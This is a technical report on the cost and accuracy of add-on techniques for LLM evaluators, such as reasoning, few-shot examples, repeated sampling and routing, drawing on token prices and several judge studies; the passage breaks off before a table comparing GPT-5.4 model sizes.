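# Cost and accuracy of add-on techniques for LLM evaluators, from small to frontier models

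## Evaluators, add-ons, model tiers and the cost of one verdict

An LLM evaluator, or LLM judge, is a large language model that gives a verdict on a piece of text, such as whether a claim holds, whether an answer is correct, or which of several answers is best. Developers use evaluators to score other models on benchmarks, supply the feedback signal in training and catch faults in deployed products (Lail and Markham, 2026, *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*). The main attraction is that an evaluator can be orders of magnitude faster and cheaper than a human annotator, according to the survey *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)*.

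Evaluators also make mistakes. A user can try to reduce them without retraining the model by having it reason before it answers, showing it solved cases, asking it to check its own verdict, fetching documents for it or letting it run code. Each of these add-ons costs money, and how much it improves accuracy depends on the model and the task.

### One claim, three tasks

One could ask an evaluator to do at least three things with a research claim like this invented one: "Eight weeks of daily vitamin D halved the number of colds among adults over 65."

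One task for an evaluator is to choose the better of two replies. The prompt contains a question (what did the vitamin D trial find?) and both replies. The judgment is relative, so both replies may be wrong, and random guessing is right half the time. Lail and Markham used a variant with four replies. Their judge scored each reply from 1 to 10, and they counted a case as correct only if the right reply alone had the top score.

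Another is to check the claim against a supplied source, such as the abstract of the trial. The prompt contains both the claim and the source, so the evaluator needs no other information. The verdict is "supported" if the abstract reports that colds halved, "refuted" if it reports a fall of 12%, and "not enough information" if it never mentions colds.

Checking the claim against the world is harder, because the evaluator must judge whether vitamin D really has this effect using only what the model learned in training and any documents a search returns. The trial may report a halving while five larger trials show no effect, so a claim can match its source and still be false.

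Models can mix these tasks up. The survey describes tests of 2023 models on HaluEval, a collection of true and made-up answers and summaries. More than half of the failures involved statements that were true in the real world but conflicted with the text in the prompt. Those models are long out of date, but the distinction still matters, and a good score on one task is weak evidence of a good score on another.

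### The five add-ons

A bare evaluator prompt contains instructions, the claim and perhaps a source, and the output is a word or two. The add-ons change the prompt or output as follows.

- Chain-of-thought means reasoning steps that the model writes before its verdict. The user can request them with one extra line in the prompt, or can turn on a thinking mode, in which the model produces a long working-out without being told how. The extra text is in the output.
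- In-context examples, or few-shot examples, are solved cases that the user places in the prompt: a claim, its evidence and the right verdict, several times over. They lengthen the input, and the same examples can serve for every claim.
- Reflection is a further call. The model receives its own verdict along with an instruction to look for errors, and it may revise. This adds a second input and a second output.
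- Retrieval fetches documents that bear on the claim and puts their text in the prompt before the verdict. It makes a check against the world look more like a check against a source, with the difference that nobody has vouched for the source.
- Code execution lets the evaluator write or run a program, for instance to recompute a percentage from a table. The program's output goes back into the prompt as evidence.

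Repeated sampling often appears alongside these. The user asks the model the same question several times and averages the scores or takes a vote, which reduces random variation but adds no new information.

### Why "small, reasoning and frontier" is not one scale

Model size and reasoning are separate choices, though discussions of evaluators often treat small, reasoning and frontier models as successive tiers. A small model is the cheap size in its provider's range, and a frontier model is the most capable one available to the public. Reasoning is a way of arriving at an answer, and in 2026 it is available in both small and frontier models.

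Anthropic's *Models overview* lists four current models, from the small Claude Haiku 5.5 to the frontier Claude Fable 5.2. All four have adaptive thinking, which varies the amount of reasoning with the difficulty of the request. Haiku 5.5 reasons by default, but according to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, users can turn thinking off unless they have chosen one of the two highest effort settings. They cannot turn it off on Fable 5.2, though the model may skip it when a request is simple. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for the predecessor of its current frontier model, lists five levels of reasoning effort, from "low" to "max", and no option to turn reasoning off.

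The effort setting can greatly affect the cost of an answer. In *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*, Willison (2026) had the model draw a pelican on a bicycle at each effort level, using the same one-line prompt. The drawing cost 0.09 cents at low effort and 3.4 cents at maximum effort, 36 times as much. Judging claims is a very different task, so the exact ratio won't carry over. But 3.4 cents is more than a short verdict from a frontier model costs (see the figures below), so a small model's low price per token does not guarantee a low cost per answer.

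Lail and Markham, by contrast, turned reasoning off for every model they tested. They sorted five models into "full", "mini" and "nano" classes by price, because providers do not publish parameter counts. They therefore compared model sizes with reasoning off. Any evaluator result needs to be reported with both the model's size and its reasoning setting, because an experiment that compares a small model without reasoning to a frontier model with it cannot show whether size or reasoning made the difference.

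### Scoring an evaluator

To score an evaluator, researchers run it on claims for which they already have an answer that they treat as correct, the gold label. Suppose that an evaluator judges 100 claims, of which 70 are right and 30 wrong (the numbers are invented):

| Gold label | Evaluator passes it | Evaluator flags it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right claim | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Wrong claim | 12 | 18 | 30 |
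| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the gold label. Here it is 63 plus 18 out of 100, or 81%, which is only 11 points above the 70% an evaluator would reach by passing every claim unread.

The two kinds of error should be reported separately. A false acceptance is a wrong claim that the evaluator passes, and a false rejection is a right claim that it flags. Here the evaluator passes 12 of the 30 wrong claims (40%) and flags 7 of the 70 right ones (10%). Real evaluators have had error rates this uneven or worse. The survey *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLM-Evaluators (aka LLM-as-Judge)* describes a test in which gpt-3.5-turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, checked summaries against their source articles. It recognised more than 95% of the faithful summaries but caught only 30 to 60% of the unfaithful ones. An evaluator that misses so many errors is nearly useless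 for screening research claims, even if its overall accuracy is high.

F1 combines precision and recall for one class of claims. For wrong claims, precision is the share of flagged claims that were really wrong (18 of 25, or 0.72), and recall is the share of wrong claims that the evaluator flagged (18 of 30, or 0.60). F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.72 × 0.60 / (0.72 + 0.60), or 0.65. For right claims, F1 is 0.87. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores, here 0.76. It keeps a large class from hiding failure on a small one, which helps when the evaluator has three verdicts to choose from and "not enough information" is the rare one.

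Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. The evaluator passes 75% of claims and 70% of claims are right, so passing 75% at random would agree with the gold labels on 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 60% of claims. Kappa is the evaluator's agreement above that level divided by the maximum possible: (0.81 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or about 0.53. By the usual reading, 0.21 to 0.40 is fair agreement and 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate. The evaluator that passed everything would have a kappa of zero.

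### What one verdict costs

Providers charge by the token, a word or piece of a word, with one price for input and a higher one for output. The cost of a verdict is then:

Cost per claim = number of calls × (input tokens × input price + (output tokens + thinking tokens) × output price + search fees + computing time)

When the calls differ in size, the total cost is the sum of the cost of each call. Thinking tokens count as output because Anthropic bills them at the output price. The user may see only a summary of the reasoning or none of it, so the length of the visible answer is a poor guide to the bill. Failed calls also add to the cost. Lail and Markham retried up to three times whenever a reply did not end in a usable score. The formula does not account for services that return several outputs for one prompt and charge for the input once, which makes repeated sampling cheaper than the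 same number of separate calls.

This example uses real prices and invented token counts. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, and Fable 5.2 at $8 and $40. Web searches cost $10 per 1,000 with either model. Suppose the plain evaluator takes 2,000 input tokens (instructions, claim, abstract) and produces 50 output tokens. Reasoning adds 400 output tokens, five examples add 5,000 input tokens, reflection adds a second call of the same size, and retrieval adds 8,000 input tokens and one search. The table gives the cost of 1,000 verdicts with each add-on applied alone.

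| Set-up | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain verdict | $0.23 | $18.00 |
| With reasoning | $0.43 | $34.00 |
| With five examples | $0.73 | $58.00 |
| With five examples, from cache | $0.28 | $19.00 |
| With reflection | $0.45 | $36.00 |
| With retrieval | $11.03 | $92.00 |

The ranking of add-ons by price depends on prompt caching. At full price, five examples cost more than any other addition to the prompt except search, and more than twice as much as reasoning. But the examples are the same for every claim, so the provider can store them after the first call and charge less each time they are reused. Cached input costs a tenth of the normal price on Haiku 5.5 and a fortieth on Fable 5.2. Storing the text for five minutes costs a quarter more than ordinary input, but a single reuse saves more than that. With caching, examples become the cheapest add-on in the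 table. Reasoning doesn't get this discount because the model generates new reasoning for each claim.

Retrieval narrows the relative cost gap between models. A plain verdict costs 80 times as much on Fable 5.2 as on Haiku 5.5. With a search the ratio falls to about 8, because the search adds the same one-cent fee on both models, and on Haiku 5.5 that fee is over 90% of the total. The effect is similar at OpenAI, which also charges one cent per search ($10 per 1,000 calls in its *Flagship models* price list). Willison points out that its small model, GPT-6 Luna, costs the same per token as Haiku 5.5 on short prompts.

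Two discounts can reduce the cost of checking thousands of claims. Anthropic halves all token prices for batch jobs, an option when the user can wait for the results. And when many claims concern one paper, the paper can be cached. Anthropic estimates a research paper in PDF form at about 125,000 tokens, which cost $1.00 of input on Fable 5.2 each time the model reads it. Rereading the paper for each of 20 claims costs $20, before any other tokens. Storing it once and reading it from the cache for the other 19 claims costs about $1.73, if the calls are close enough together. Anthropic charges five times the usual Haiku 5.5 rates once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, so reading a whole paper with that model costs about 6 cents rather than just over one.

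The plain Fable row is a lower bound, because thinking is always available to that model and its output can't be held to 50 tokens. Real evaluation tasks can also be far bigger than the example. PaperBench, a test in which AI agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, needs a judge to grade 8,316 criteria. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the grading cost at $66 per paper with o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, and about $830 with the larger o1, or roughly 16 cents and $2 per criterion. Computing time often adds very little. Anthropic's hosted code execution costs at most $0.05 an hour, though rerunning a paper's full analysis on rented graphics processors can cost much more.

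Prices date quickly. Lail and Markham report cost ratios instead of dollars because they consider ratios more stable, which is sensible within one experiment but less safe across model generations. Haiku 4.5 and Fable 5.1, the predecessors of the two models above, cost $1 and $10 per million input tokens, a ratio of 10, compared with 80 for the current pair. The same text also counts as about 30% more tokens on Haiku 5.5 than on Haiku 4.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, so even the token is not a constant unit. Readers of an older study are better off applying current prices to its token counts.

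### Comparing options on cost and accuracy together

An option is dominated if another option is at least as good on both cost and accuracy and better on one of them. The options that aren't dominated make up the Pareto frontier, and a buyer who cares only about cost and accuracy can ignore the rest. Hugging Face gives an example from tests of web-browsing agents, in which one agent reached 40% accuracy for $1,577 and another reached 42% for $171. The two-point gap might be noise, but that hardly matters when the first agent cost about nine times as much.

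The frontier says which options are worth considering, and choosing among them takes another number, the marginal cost per extra correct verdict. This is the added cost per claim divided by the added accuracy. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the set-ups in the cost table had these accuracies:

| Set-up | Cost of 1,000 verdicts | Correct verdicts | Marginal cost per extra correct verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
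| Haiku 5.5, plain | $0.23 | 700 | – |
| Haiku 5.5 with reasoning | $0.43 | 760 | $0.003 |
| Haiku 5.5 with retrieval | $11.03 | 820 | $0.18 |
| Fable 5.2, plain | $18.00 | 800 | dominated |
| Fable 5.2 with reasoning | $34.00 | 840 | $1.15 |

Each step is measured from the option before it on the frontier. Compared with the plain Haiku evaluator, retrieval on the small model adds 120 correct verdicts for $11. The last row adds another 20 for about $23 more, or $1.15 each, which is the relevant price when deciding whether to pay for the larger model. Measured from the plain Haiku evaluator, the last row adds 140 correct verdicts for about $34, but the average of 24 cents each understates the price of the final 20.

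Dividing cost by accuracy gain gives an unreliable figure when the gain is small. Lail and Markham had 1,753 test cases, a large number for this kind of work, and the 95% confidence interval on a single accuracy figure still extended about 2 points either way. If a measured gain of 2 points might really be 1 or 4, then $1.15 might really be $2.30 or 57 cents, and if the gain might be zero, the cost per point has no upper limit. The measure also treats every correct verdict as equally valuable, although letting a wrong claim through may do much more harm than flagging a right one.

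## Step-by-step reasoning and worked examples, tested on the same judges

Studies of single add-ons are hard to compare because each uses its own models, test items and prompts. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by testing several add-ons on the same three judges, which were small open Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The models' thinking mode can be turned on or off, so the effect of reasoning can be measured separately from the effect of model size.

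The test items came from RewardBench, a benchmark of prompts that each have two replies, one known to be better. The Chat category contains ordinary requests, Chat Hard contains pairs of replies that are hard to tell apart, Safety mostly tests when to refuse, and Reasoning covers maths and programming. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, so favouring the first reply could not raise its score.

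The plain judge saw only the prompt and the two replies. The other set-ups added three, five or seven solved examples, a rubric (a short list of criteria), a reference answer written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a vote over several verdicts, or thinking. The 4B judge had these accuracies, in percent:

| Set-up | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Maths and code | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
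| Plain | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 |
| Vote | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| Seven examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 |
| Rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 |
| Reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 |
| Thinking | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 |

Thinking added 10.5 points and used 1.82 times the computation of a plain verdict, while seven examples added 4.5 points and used 8.16 times as much as the plain verdict. Jayarao and colleagues used a formula to estimate computation in floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps the model performs. The smaller judges gained about as much from thinking, with increases of 10.1 points at 0.6B and 10.3 at 1.7B.

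The rubric and the reference answer look better than one would expect from the paper's headline. On average across the four categories, the rubric added 4.9 points with 1.28 times the computation, and the reference answer added 6.2 points with 1.42 times. Both added more points than seven examples did, with much less computation.

But the reference figure covers only the cost of reading the reference, not the cost of having Claude 3.5 Sonnet write it. Judging by the extra computation, the reference made the prompt about 50% longer. If output costs five times as much as input, writing the reference at the judge's own prices costs about as much as one more plain verdict. At the 80-to-1 price gap between Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5, it costs as much as 87 plain verdicts. A reference answer is therefore good value if it already exists or many replies can share it, but otherwise it is the most expensive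 add-on in the table.

The paper reports results with thinking only for the plain prompt, so it is unclear how much a rubric or a few examples would help a judge that already uses thinking.

### Safety items and the smallest judge

On Safety, every add-on except voting beat thinking. The rubric raised the 4B judge's accuracy from 84.2% to 95.3%, while thinking raised it to 87.7%. For the 1.7B judge, the rubric added almost 13 points and thinking added 0.1. Jayarao and colleagues say this is because judging safety means applying a policy, and a checklist conveys that policy better than a judge can work it out through open-ended reasoning.

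The rubric's gain may instead come from containing some of the answers. The researchers wrote a separate rubric for each subset of RewardBench, and several of the safety rubrics specify which behaviour is right. One begins by stating that the correct response is to refuse dangerous requests. Someone checking research claims can't supply that answer in advance, because the task is to work out which kind of claim to reject. Without the Safety category, the rubric's average gain at 4B falls to 2.8 points, slightly less than the 3.5 points from seven examples.

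Add-ons can do little for a weak model. On Chat Hard, the smallest judge (0.6B) scored between 44.5% and 48.9% in every set-up, including with thinking, which is no better than guessing. The reference answer lowered its overall average by 1.3 points. The rubric lowered its Safety score from 47.8% to 44.0%, although the paper says rubrics help with safety at every size. Part of that drop may come from formatting, since the share of safety verdicts in an unusable format rose from 2.8% to 5.8%.

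Thinking raised the 0.6B judge's accuracy on ordinary chat from 64.0% to 83.0% and on maths and code from 51.5% to 70.3%. Seven examples raised its Safety score to 58.0%, so the paper's statement that this model stays below 50% on Safety is true only of the plain and thinking judges.

Thinking also made the 4B judge's verdicts more consistent. When Jayarao and colleagues swapped the order of the replies, 91.3% of verdicts stayed the same with thinking, compared with 83.4% without. When they had a second model pad the worse reply with extra words, consistency was 83.5% with thinking and 73.9% without. This matters for research claims, which often come with long, confident explanations. But thinking lowered consistency by two points on Chat Hard items that included a sentence saying which system or person had written a reply.

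### The same experiment priced in money

Comparing the techniques by computation makes sense for a laboratory that runs its own hardware. For users who pay by the token, the comparison shifts in favour of examples, because they add input tokens, which are cheaper than the output tokens that thinking adds.

The paper's appendix splits the computation into reading the prompt and writing the reply. The money column below treats both parts as proportional to tokens and charges output at five times the input price, which is Anthropic's ratio for Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2. All costs are multiples of the cost of a plain verdict from the 4B judge.

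| Set-up | Accuracy gain (points) | Computation | Money |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rubric | 4.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Reference answer, already written | 6.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Seven examples, full price | 4.5 | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| Seven examples, from cache | 4.5 | – | 1.6 |
| Thinking | 10.5 | 1.8 | 3.2 |

At full price, examples still cost more than thinking, but the ratio falls from more than 4 to about 1.6. When output costs six times as much as input, the cost multiples are 4.8 for examples and 3.4 for thinking.

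Caching reverses the cost order, as in the earlier cost table, making worked examples cheaper than step-by-step reasoning. When cached text is billed at a tenth of the normal input price, a verdict with the seven examples costs 1.6 times as much as a plain verdict and half as much as one with reasoning. The paper's warning that examples are the expensive option applies to users who pay full price for the same text every time.

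The table's estimate is rough, and it somewhat overstates the cost of using seven examples. The formula includes a term that grows with the square of the prompt's length, so doubling the length more than doubles the computation, though a provider would charge exactly double. The appendix also lists the same input computation for all three model sizes, which cannot be right in absolute terms, so the figures are useful only for comparing set-ups on one model.

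Even when cached, worked examples cost more than the rubric and improve accuracy slightly less on average, though the rubric's accuracy lead comes from the Safety items. Switching from the rubric to thinking yields 5.7 more correct verdicts per 100 claims, and each additional correct verdict costs about as much as 35 plain verdicts. That is less than a cent on Haiku 5.5, where plain verdicts cost $0.23 per 1,000. It would be about 63 cents on Fable 5.2 if the gain were the same on a model of that size, which there is good reason to doubt.

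### Maths and code against knowledge

Thinking gained the 4B judge 10.5 points on average, but the gain varied widely by category, from 19.0 points on maths and code and 18.7 on Chat Hard to 3.5 on Safety and 1.0 on Chat. At the prices used above, it multiplied the cost by 4.8 on maths and code, 3.3 on Chat Hard and about 2.5 on Safety and Chat, so the cost grew most where the gains were largest.

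Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found the same pattern on a wider set of tests. They ran Qwen3 judges of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, with reasoning on and off, on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. JudgeBench is harder, and half of its 620 items are college-level knowledge questions. Reasoning gave the largest gains for its cost in maths and coding. It helped little on safety and knowledge items, and made the judge worse on some of them.

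Their overall figures look less favourable to reasoning than those of Jayarao and colleagues:

| Qwen3 judge | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Gain (points) | Tokens, as a multiple |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | 8.3 | 19 |
| 4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | 4.5 | 6 |
| 8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | 5.7 | 6 |

For the 4B judge, the two papers' figures differ mostly because they measure different things. Zhang and colleagues count the tokens the judge generates, while Jayarao and colleagues also count the work of reading the prompt, which is large and hardly changes when the judge thinks. Thinking increased the output of Jayarao and colleagues' 4B judge about fivefold, close to the sixfold increase in the table. The increase in monetary cost falls between the output-only figure and the one that includes reading the prompt.

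The added cost of step-by-step reasoning also varies with the material. On three sets of training and test data, reasoning multiplied the 4B judge's cost by 3.4, 4.7 and 11.2. Anyone budgeting for a new kind of claim needs to measure this multiple on a sample.

Zhang and colleagues' example cases suggest why the gains differ. One JudgeBench item asked how many times 7 divides into the product of the whole numbers up to 50. The judge without reasoning preferred the reply with the more detailed explanation, which had miscounted the factors of 7 in 49. The reasoning judge counted correctly (seven multiples of 7, plus one extra factor from 49, makes eight) and chose the right reply. The judge could derive the answer to this item from the text it was given.

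On a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration, however, the judge without reasoning picked the correct reply. The reasoning judge introduced its own claims about tuning forks, settled on a different answer option and marked the correct reply down. A third item was about why Mars is red. One reply gave the cause as iron oxide and the other as copper oxide. Both judges picked the correct reply, so the reasoning was unnecessary.

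These three cases are hand-picked, but the explanation is plausible. Reasoning lets a judge check a derivation, but it cannot supply a fact that the model never learned. Many research claims are more like the tuning fork case than the count of sevens. Reasoning can help a judge recompute a percentage from a table, but it won't help the judge decide whether a drug works unless the evidence is in the prompt.

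Zhang and colleagues say that larger judges have less to gain from choosing the better of the two modes, with or without reasoning, because they already do well without it. Their averages fit this only loosely, since the 8B judge gained more than the 4B one. In the experiment by Jayarao and colleagues, the gain from reasoning was nearly constant from 0.6B to 4B. Neither study tested judges above 8 billion parameters, so the trend up to frontier size is a guess.

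### Learning when to reason

A judge should use reasoning selectively if it helps on some items and is wasted on others. Jayarao and colleagues counted how often the 4B judge was right only with thinking and how often it was right only without it. On Chat, the judge was right in both modes on 93.4% of items and only with thinking on 2.7%. On Chat Hard, it was right only with thinking on 22.5% of items and only without it on 4.0%. On maths and code, the corresponding figures were 16.6% and 1.7%.

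Zhang and colleagues asked the models a yes-or-no question before each verdict about whether they needed to reason. The models answered yes in more than 99% of cases, so accuracy and cost were practically the same as with reasoning always on.

Their alternative is a trained router called RACER (Robust Adaptive Cost-Efficient Routing), a small neural network that reads a numerical summary of the prompt and both replies and decides whether to turn reasoning on. To train it, they ran the judge in both modes on about 40,000 pairs and recorded whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it took. The router then solves this problem:

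maximise the average of r, subject to the average of c being at most C

Here r is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong, c is the cost relative to a verdict without reasoning, and C is the budget. The method turns the budget into a price, λ, for each unit of cost. Leaving some refinements aside, the router picks reasoning when

expected gain in accuracy > λ × extra cost

If λ is 0.02 and reasoning uses five extra units of the budget, the router selects reasoning only when the predicted increase in the chance of a correct verdict is more than 10 percentage points. During training, λ rises when the router exceeds the budget and falls towards zero when the budget is more than enough.

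The method is called "robust" because it is meant to handle claims that differ from the training data. It gives more weight to training items that the judge got wrong, in proportion to exp((r̄ − r)/τ), where r̄ is the average accuracy and τ sets the strength. With τ at 1, the value used in the main tests, a wrong verdict counts about 2.7 times as much as a right one. A similar formula can give more weight to expensive items. Zhang and colleagues tried this by training routers on cheap items and testing them on more expensive ones with a budget of 2. The version with the extra weight stayed within the budget but lost some accuracy, while the ordinary version could exceed the budget. They switched this cost safeguard off for the main benchmark tests.

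The clearest results come from a pair of 8-billion-parameter Llama models, one trained to reason and one not:

| Policy | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---:|---:|
| Never reason | 67.3% | 1.0 |
| Random choice | 73.0% | 2.4 |
| RACER, budget 2 | 79.4% | 2.1 |
| RACER, budget 2.5 | 80.4% | 2.5 |
| Always reason | 79.9% | 4.1 |

RACER kept about 95% of the gain from always reasoning, at half the cost. With a little more money, it was slightly more accurate than the judge that always reasoned, which is possible because reasoning turns some correct verdicts into wrong ones.

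RACER's advantage over other trained routers is much smaller. With a budget of 4, it beat the best of three rivals by 0.6 to 1.1 points on the Qwen3 judges. One rival, which looks up similar past items, was up to 3.2 points less accurate but cost about a third less, so it is also on the Pareto frontier. The cost figures leave out the cost of running the router, which uses a separate 4-billion-parameter model to summarise the texts. That is not a trivial addition for a 4B judge. Whichever router is used, reasoning on a chosen fraction of items captures most of the benefit.

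### Models that reason without being asked

The judges discussed so far let users turn reasoning on or off. Frontier models increasingly lack that setting, which makes it hard to measure what reasoning adds. The standard method compares a prompt that asks for step-by-step work with one that asks for the answer alone. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) showed in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that models often reason even when asked for the answer alone. They tested models on solving problems, not on judging, but the same difficulty applies to both.

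They obtained the direct answer in two ways. For the "requested" answer, they prompted the model to give the final answer without any working. For the "forced" answer, they wrote the opening of the reply and stopped the model after 16 more tokens, which left no room to reason. Across 29 open models of up to 35 billion parameters, 43% of requested answers to grade-school maths problems ran past 16 tokens, and most of those contained reasoning steps.

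The strongest model in the study, Qwen4-Max, ran with its reasoning mode off. On 398 competition maths problems, step-by-step prompting improved it by 2.7 points over its requested answers and by 16.0 points over its forced ones. The model had given long answers to 79% of the requests, so most of the benefit was already in the baseline. Ariel and colleagues offer a simple correction:

gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − w) × gain over forced answers

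where w is the share of requested answers that came back long. For Qwen4-Max this gives 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7.

Both numbers are correct, but a user deciding whether to add "think step by step" to a prompt should expect the 2.7, while the 16.0 is closer to how much written reasoning helps the model. The choice between forced and requested direct answers also affects whether stronger models appear to benefit much more than weaker ones. On the same maths benchmark, models that were 10 points more accurate gained 10.7 points more from step-by-step prompting when measured against forced answers, but only 0.3 points more against requested ones.

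The correction fails on HotpotQA, where the model answers questions from supplied Wikipedia passages. The median gain from step-by-step prompting there was only 0.7 points. Of the four benchmarks, HotpotQA most resembles checking a claim against a source.

The baseline judges in the Qwen3 experiments also wrote more than a bare verdict. Zhang and colleagues asked their non-reasoning judge to compare the replies and give a short explanation before its verdict. The plain 4B judge of Jayarao and colleagues spent about a quarter as much computation on output as on reading the prompt, so it was clearly writing more than a letter. Their gains measure long reasoning against a brief explanation, and the gain over a bare verdict could well be larger. Some models cannot give a bare verdict at all. *SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of small judges, limited verdicts to ten tokens in one setting, and models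 that always think used up all ten before reaching a verdict.

Examples can lower a model's accuracy by teaching it not to reason. When Ariel and colleagues showed their models five solved maths problems with only the final answers, the share of long replies fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. Accuracy fell by 5.7 points when the models were otherwise free to write at length, and rose by 2.9 points when they were already limited to a few words. Something similar may have happened to the 0.6B judge. With three examples, its output took 29% to 39% less computation in three of the four categories, and its accuracy on maths and code did not improve.

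This supports using examples that show the working, or at least the method. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Reasoning Skills*, stored short summaries of methods that had worked on earlier problems and put the relevant ones in the prompt. Models then used fewer reasoning tokens and were more accurate on maths and coding tasks. Nobody seems to have tried this on judges, but it would add cheap input tokens while reducing expensive output tokens.

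For a model that always reasons, the practical choice is how much reasoning to use. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models mark 600 answers to very difficult exam questions, with the correct answer in the prompt. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and lowering the effort from medium to low made no difference. That result is weaker than it sounds, because all 60 judge designs agreed on 429 of the answers and the researchers used the shared verdict as the gold label. Every design was therefore right on those answers by definition, so only the other 171 could show a difference. The task also mostly required matching an answer to a key, which takes little reasoning.

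In that study, longer prompts with examples, detailed instructions and a reasoning procedure rarely changed accuracy, but they reduced the share of errors that were false acceptances by 28.9 percentage points. That could be useful for screening research claims even if accuracy doesn't improve. The study's design cannot separate the effect of the examples from that of the instructions.

Reasoning effort mattered more when the material was long and complicated. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) tested judges that review the steps AI agents take when operating a computer. More effort generally improved the verdicts, and a smaller model at higher effort was often better and cheaper than a larger model at low effort. At maximum effort, agreement with human labels (macro-F1) was 75.7 for the smallest model, 80.9 for the middle one, and only slightly higher for the largest, at 82.0. A little reasoning was sometimes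 worse than none, perhaps because a low limit cuts the model off before it finishes reasoning.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter judge with thinking reached 84.0% on JudgeBench, matching OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.6 with reasoning turned off. The small judge used a median of 3,319 thinking tokens per verdict, about eight times the 400 assumed in the earlier cost table, and took nearly two minutes per verdict on a laptop. At Haiku 5.5's prices, 1,000 such verdicts would cost about $1.90, far below the $18 for plain verdicts from Fable 5.2, so the delay may be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

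The same paper compared the thinking judge with a model of equal size that scores the available options in 0.7 seconds without writing any text. The thinking judge was 15.7 points more accurate on JudgeBench. But when the fast model had a reference answer, it scored 4 points above the thinking judge, a difference that could be chance. This is consistent with the Qwen3 experiment, where reference answers also worked well, because a judge given the right answer has much less to work out.

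All of this concerns the judge's own reasoning. Showing the judge the reasoning of the model that wrote the answer can make it accept many more wrong answers. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge graded 70 right and 70 wrong answers. It accepted 24 of the wrong ones when it saw only the answers, and 61 when it also saw the reasoning behind them.

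## Criteria, a scored example and repeated sampling across three model sizes

Long reasoning made a verdict from the 4B Qwen3 judge about three times as expensive. Lail and Markham switched reasoning off and tested adding a sentence on what to look for, adding a scored example, scoring each reply several times, and using a larger model for doubtful cases. They work for Composo AI, which sells evaluation, but anyone can use the two techniques they recommend without buying a product.

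The 1,753 items come from RewardBench 2 and cover factuality, relevance, maths, precise formatting instructions and safety. The judge scores each item's four replies in separate calls, writing a short explanation before each score out of 10. A tie for the top score counts as an error.

| Set-up | Model | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| One score per reply | GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 1.0 |
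| One score, criterion | GPT-5.4 | 74.7% | 1.1 |
| Eight scores | GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 5.0 |
| Eight scores, criterion | GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 5.3 |
| Eight scores | GPT-5.4 mini | 79.2% | 1.2 |
| Eight scores, criterion | GPT-5.4 mini | 81.5% | 1.2 |
| Eight scores | GPT-5.4 nano | 71.4% | 0.4 |
| Eight scores, criterion | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.8% | 1.3 |

### Why eight scores beat one

A language model's output is partly random, so a judge may give the same reply a 7 on one call and an 8 on the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge's scores average 8.4 for the right reply and 7.9 for the best wrong one. If each reply is scored once, both will often get an 8, and the wrong reply will sometimes score higher. Averaging eight scores per reply makes ties rarer, because the mean moves in steps of an eighth of a point, and it cuts the random variance to an eighth of a single score's.

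Much of the 9.8-point gain seems to come from breaking ties. With one score per reply, GPT-5.4 was right on 71.7% of items, tied on 20.4% and preferred a wrong reply on about 8%. With eight scores, it was right on 81.5%, tied on 4.5% and wrong on 14%. Averaging resolved most of the ties, but only about three in five of those resolved went to the right reply.

Breaking ties at random might have worked almost as well as averaging eight scores. If every tie was between the right reply and one other, random tie-breaking would have raised the single-score result to about 82% and the eight-score result to about 84%, so averaging would have added 2 points instead of 10. This is a rough bound because Lail and Markham don't say which replies were tied, but it fits the experiment by Jayarao and colleagues, whose 4B judge picked a winner directly and gained only 0.9 points from a vote. An evaluator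 that answers "supported" or "refuted" has no ties to break, so its gain would probably be closer to 0.9 points.

Eight scores cost five times as much as one, because the estimate includes the input cost once and the output cost eight times. This implies that output made up about 57% of the cost of a single score, so three scores would cost about 2.1 times as much as one. Three scores captured roughly 70% of the accuracy gain.

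Repeated sampling improved accuracy even with the temperature (the control for randomness) set to zero. Eight scores raised it from 72.5% to 77.1%, because the service's outputs still varied at that setting.

### Smaller models gain more

The full, mini and nano versions of GPT-5.4 had these accuracies, in percent:

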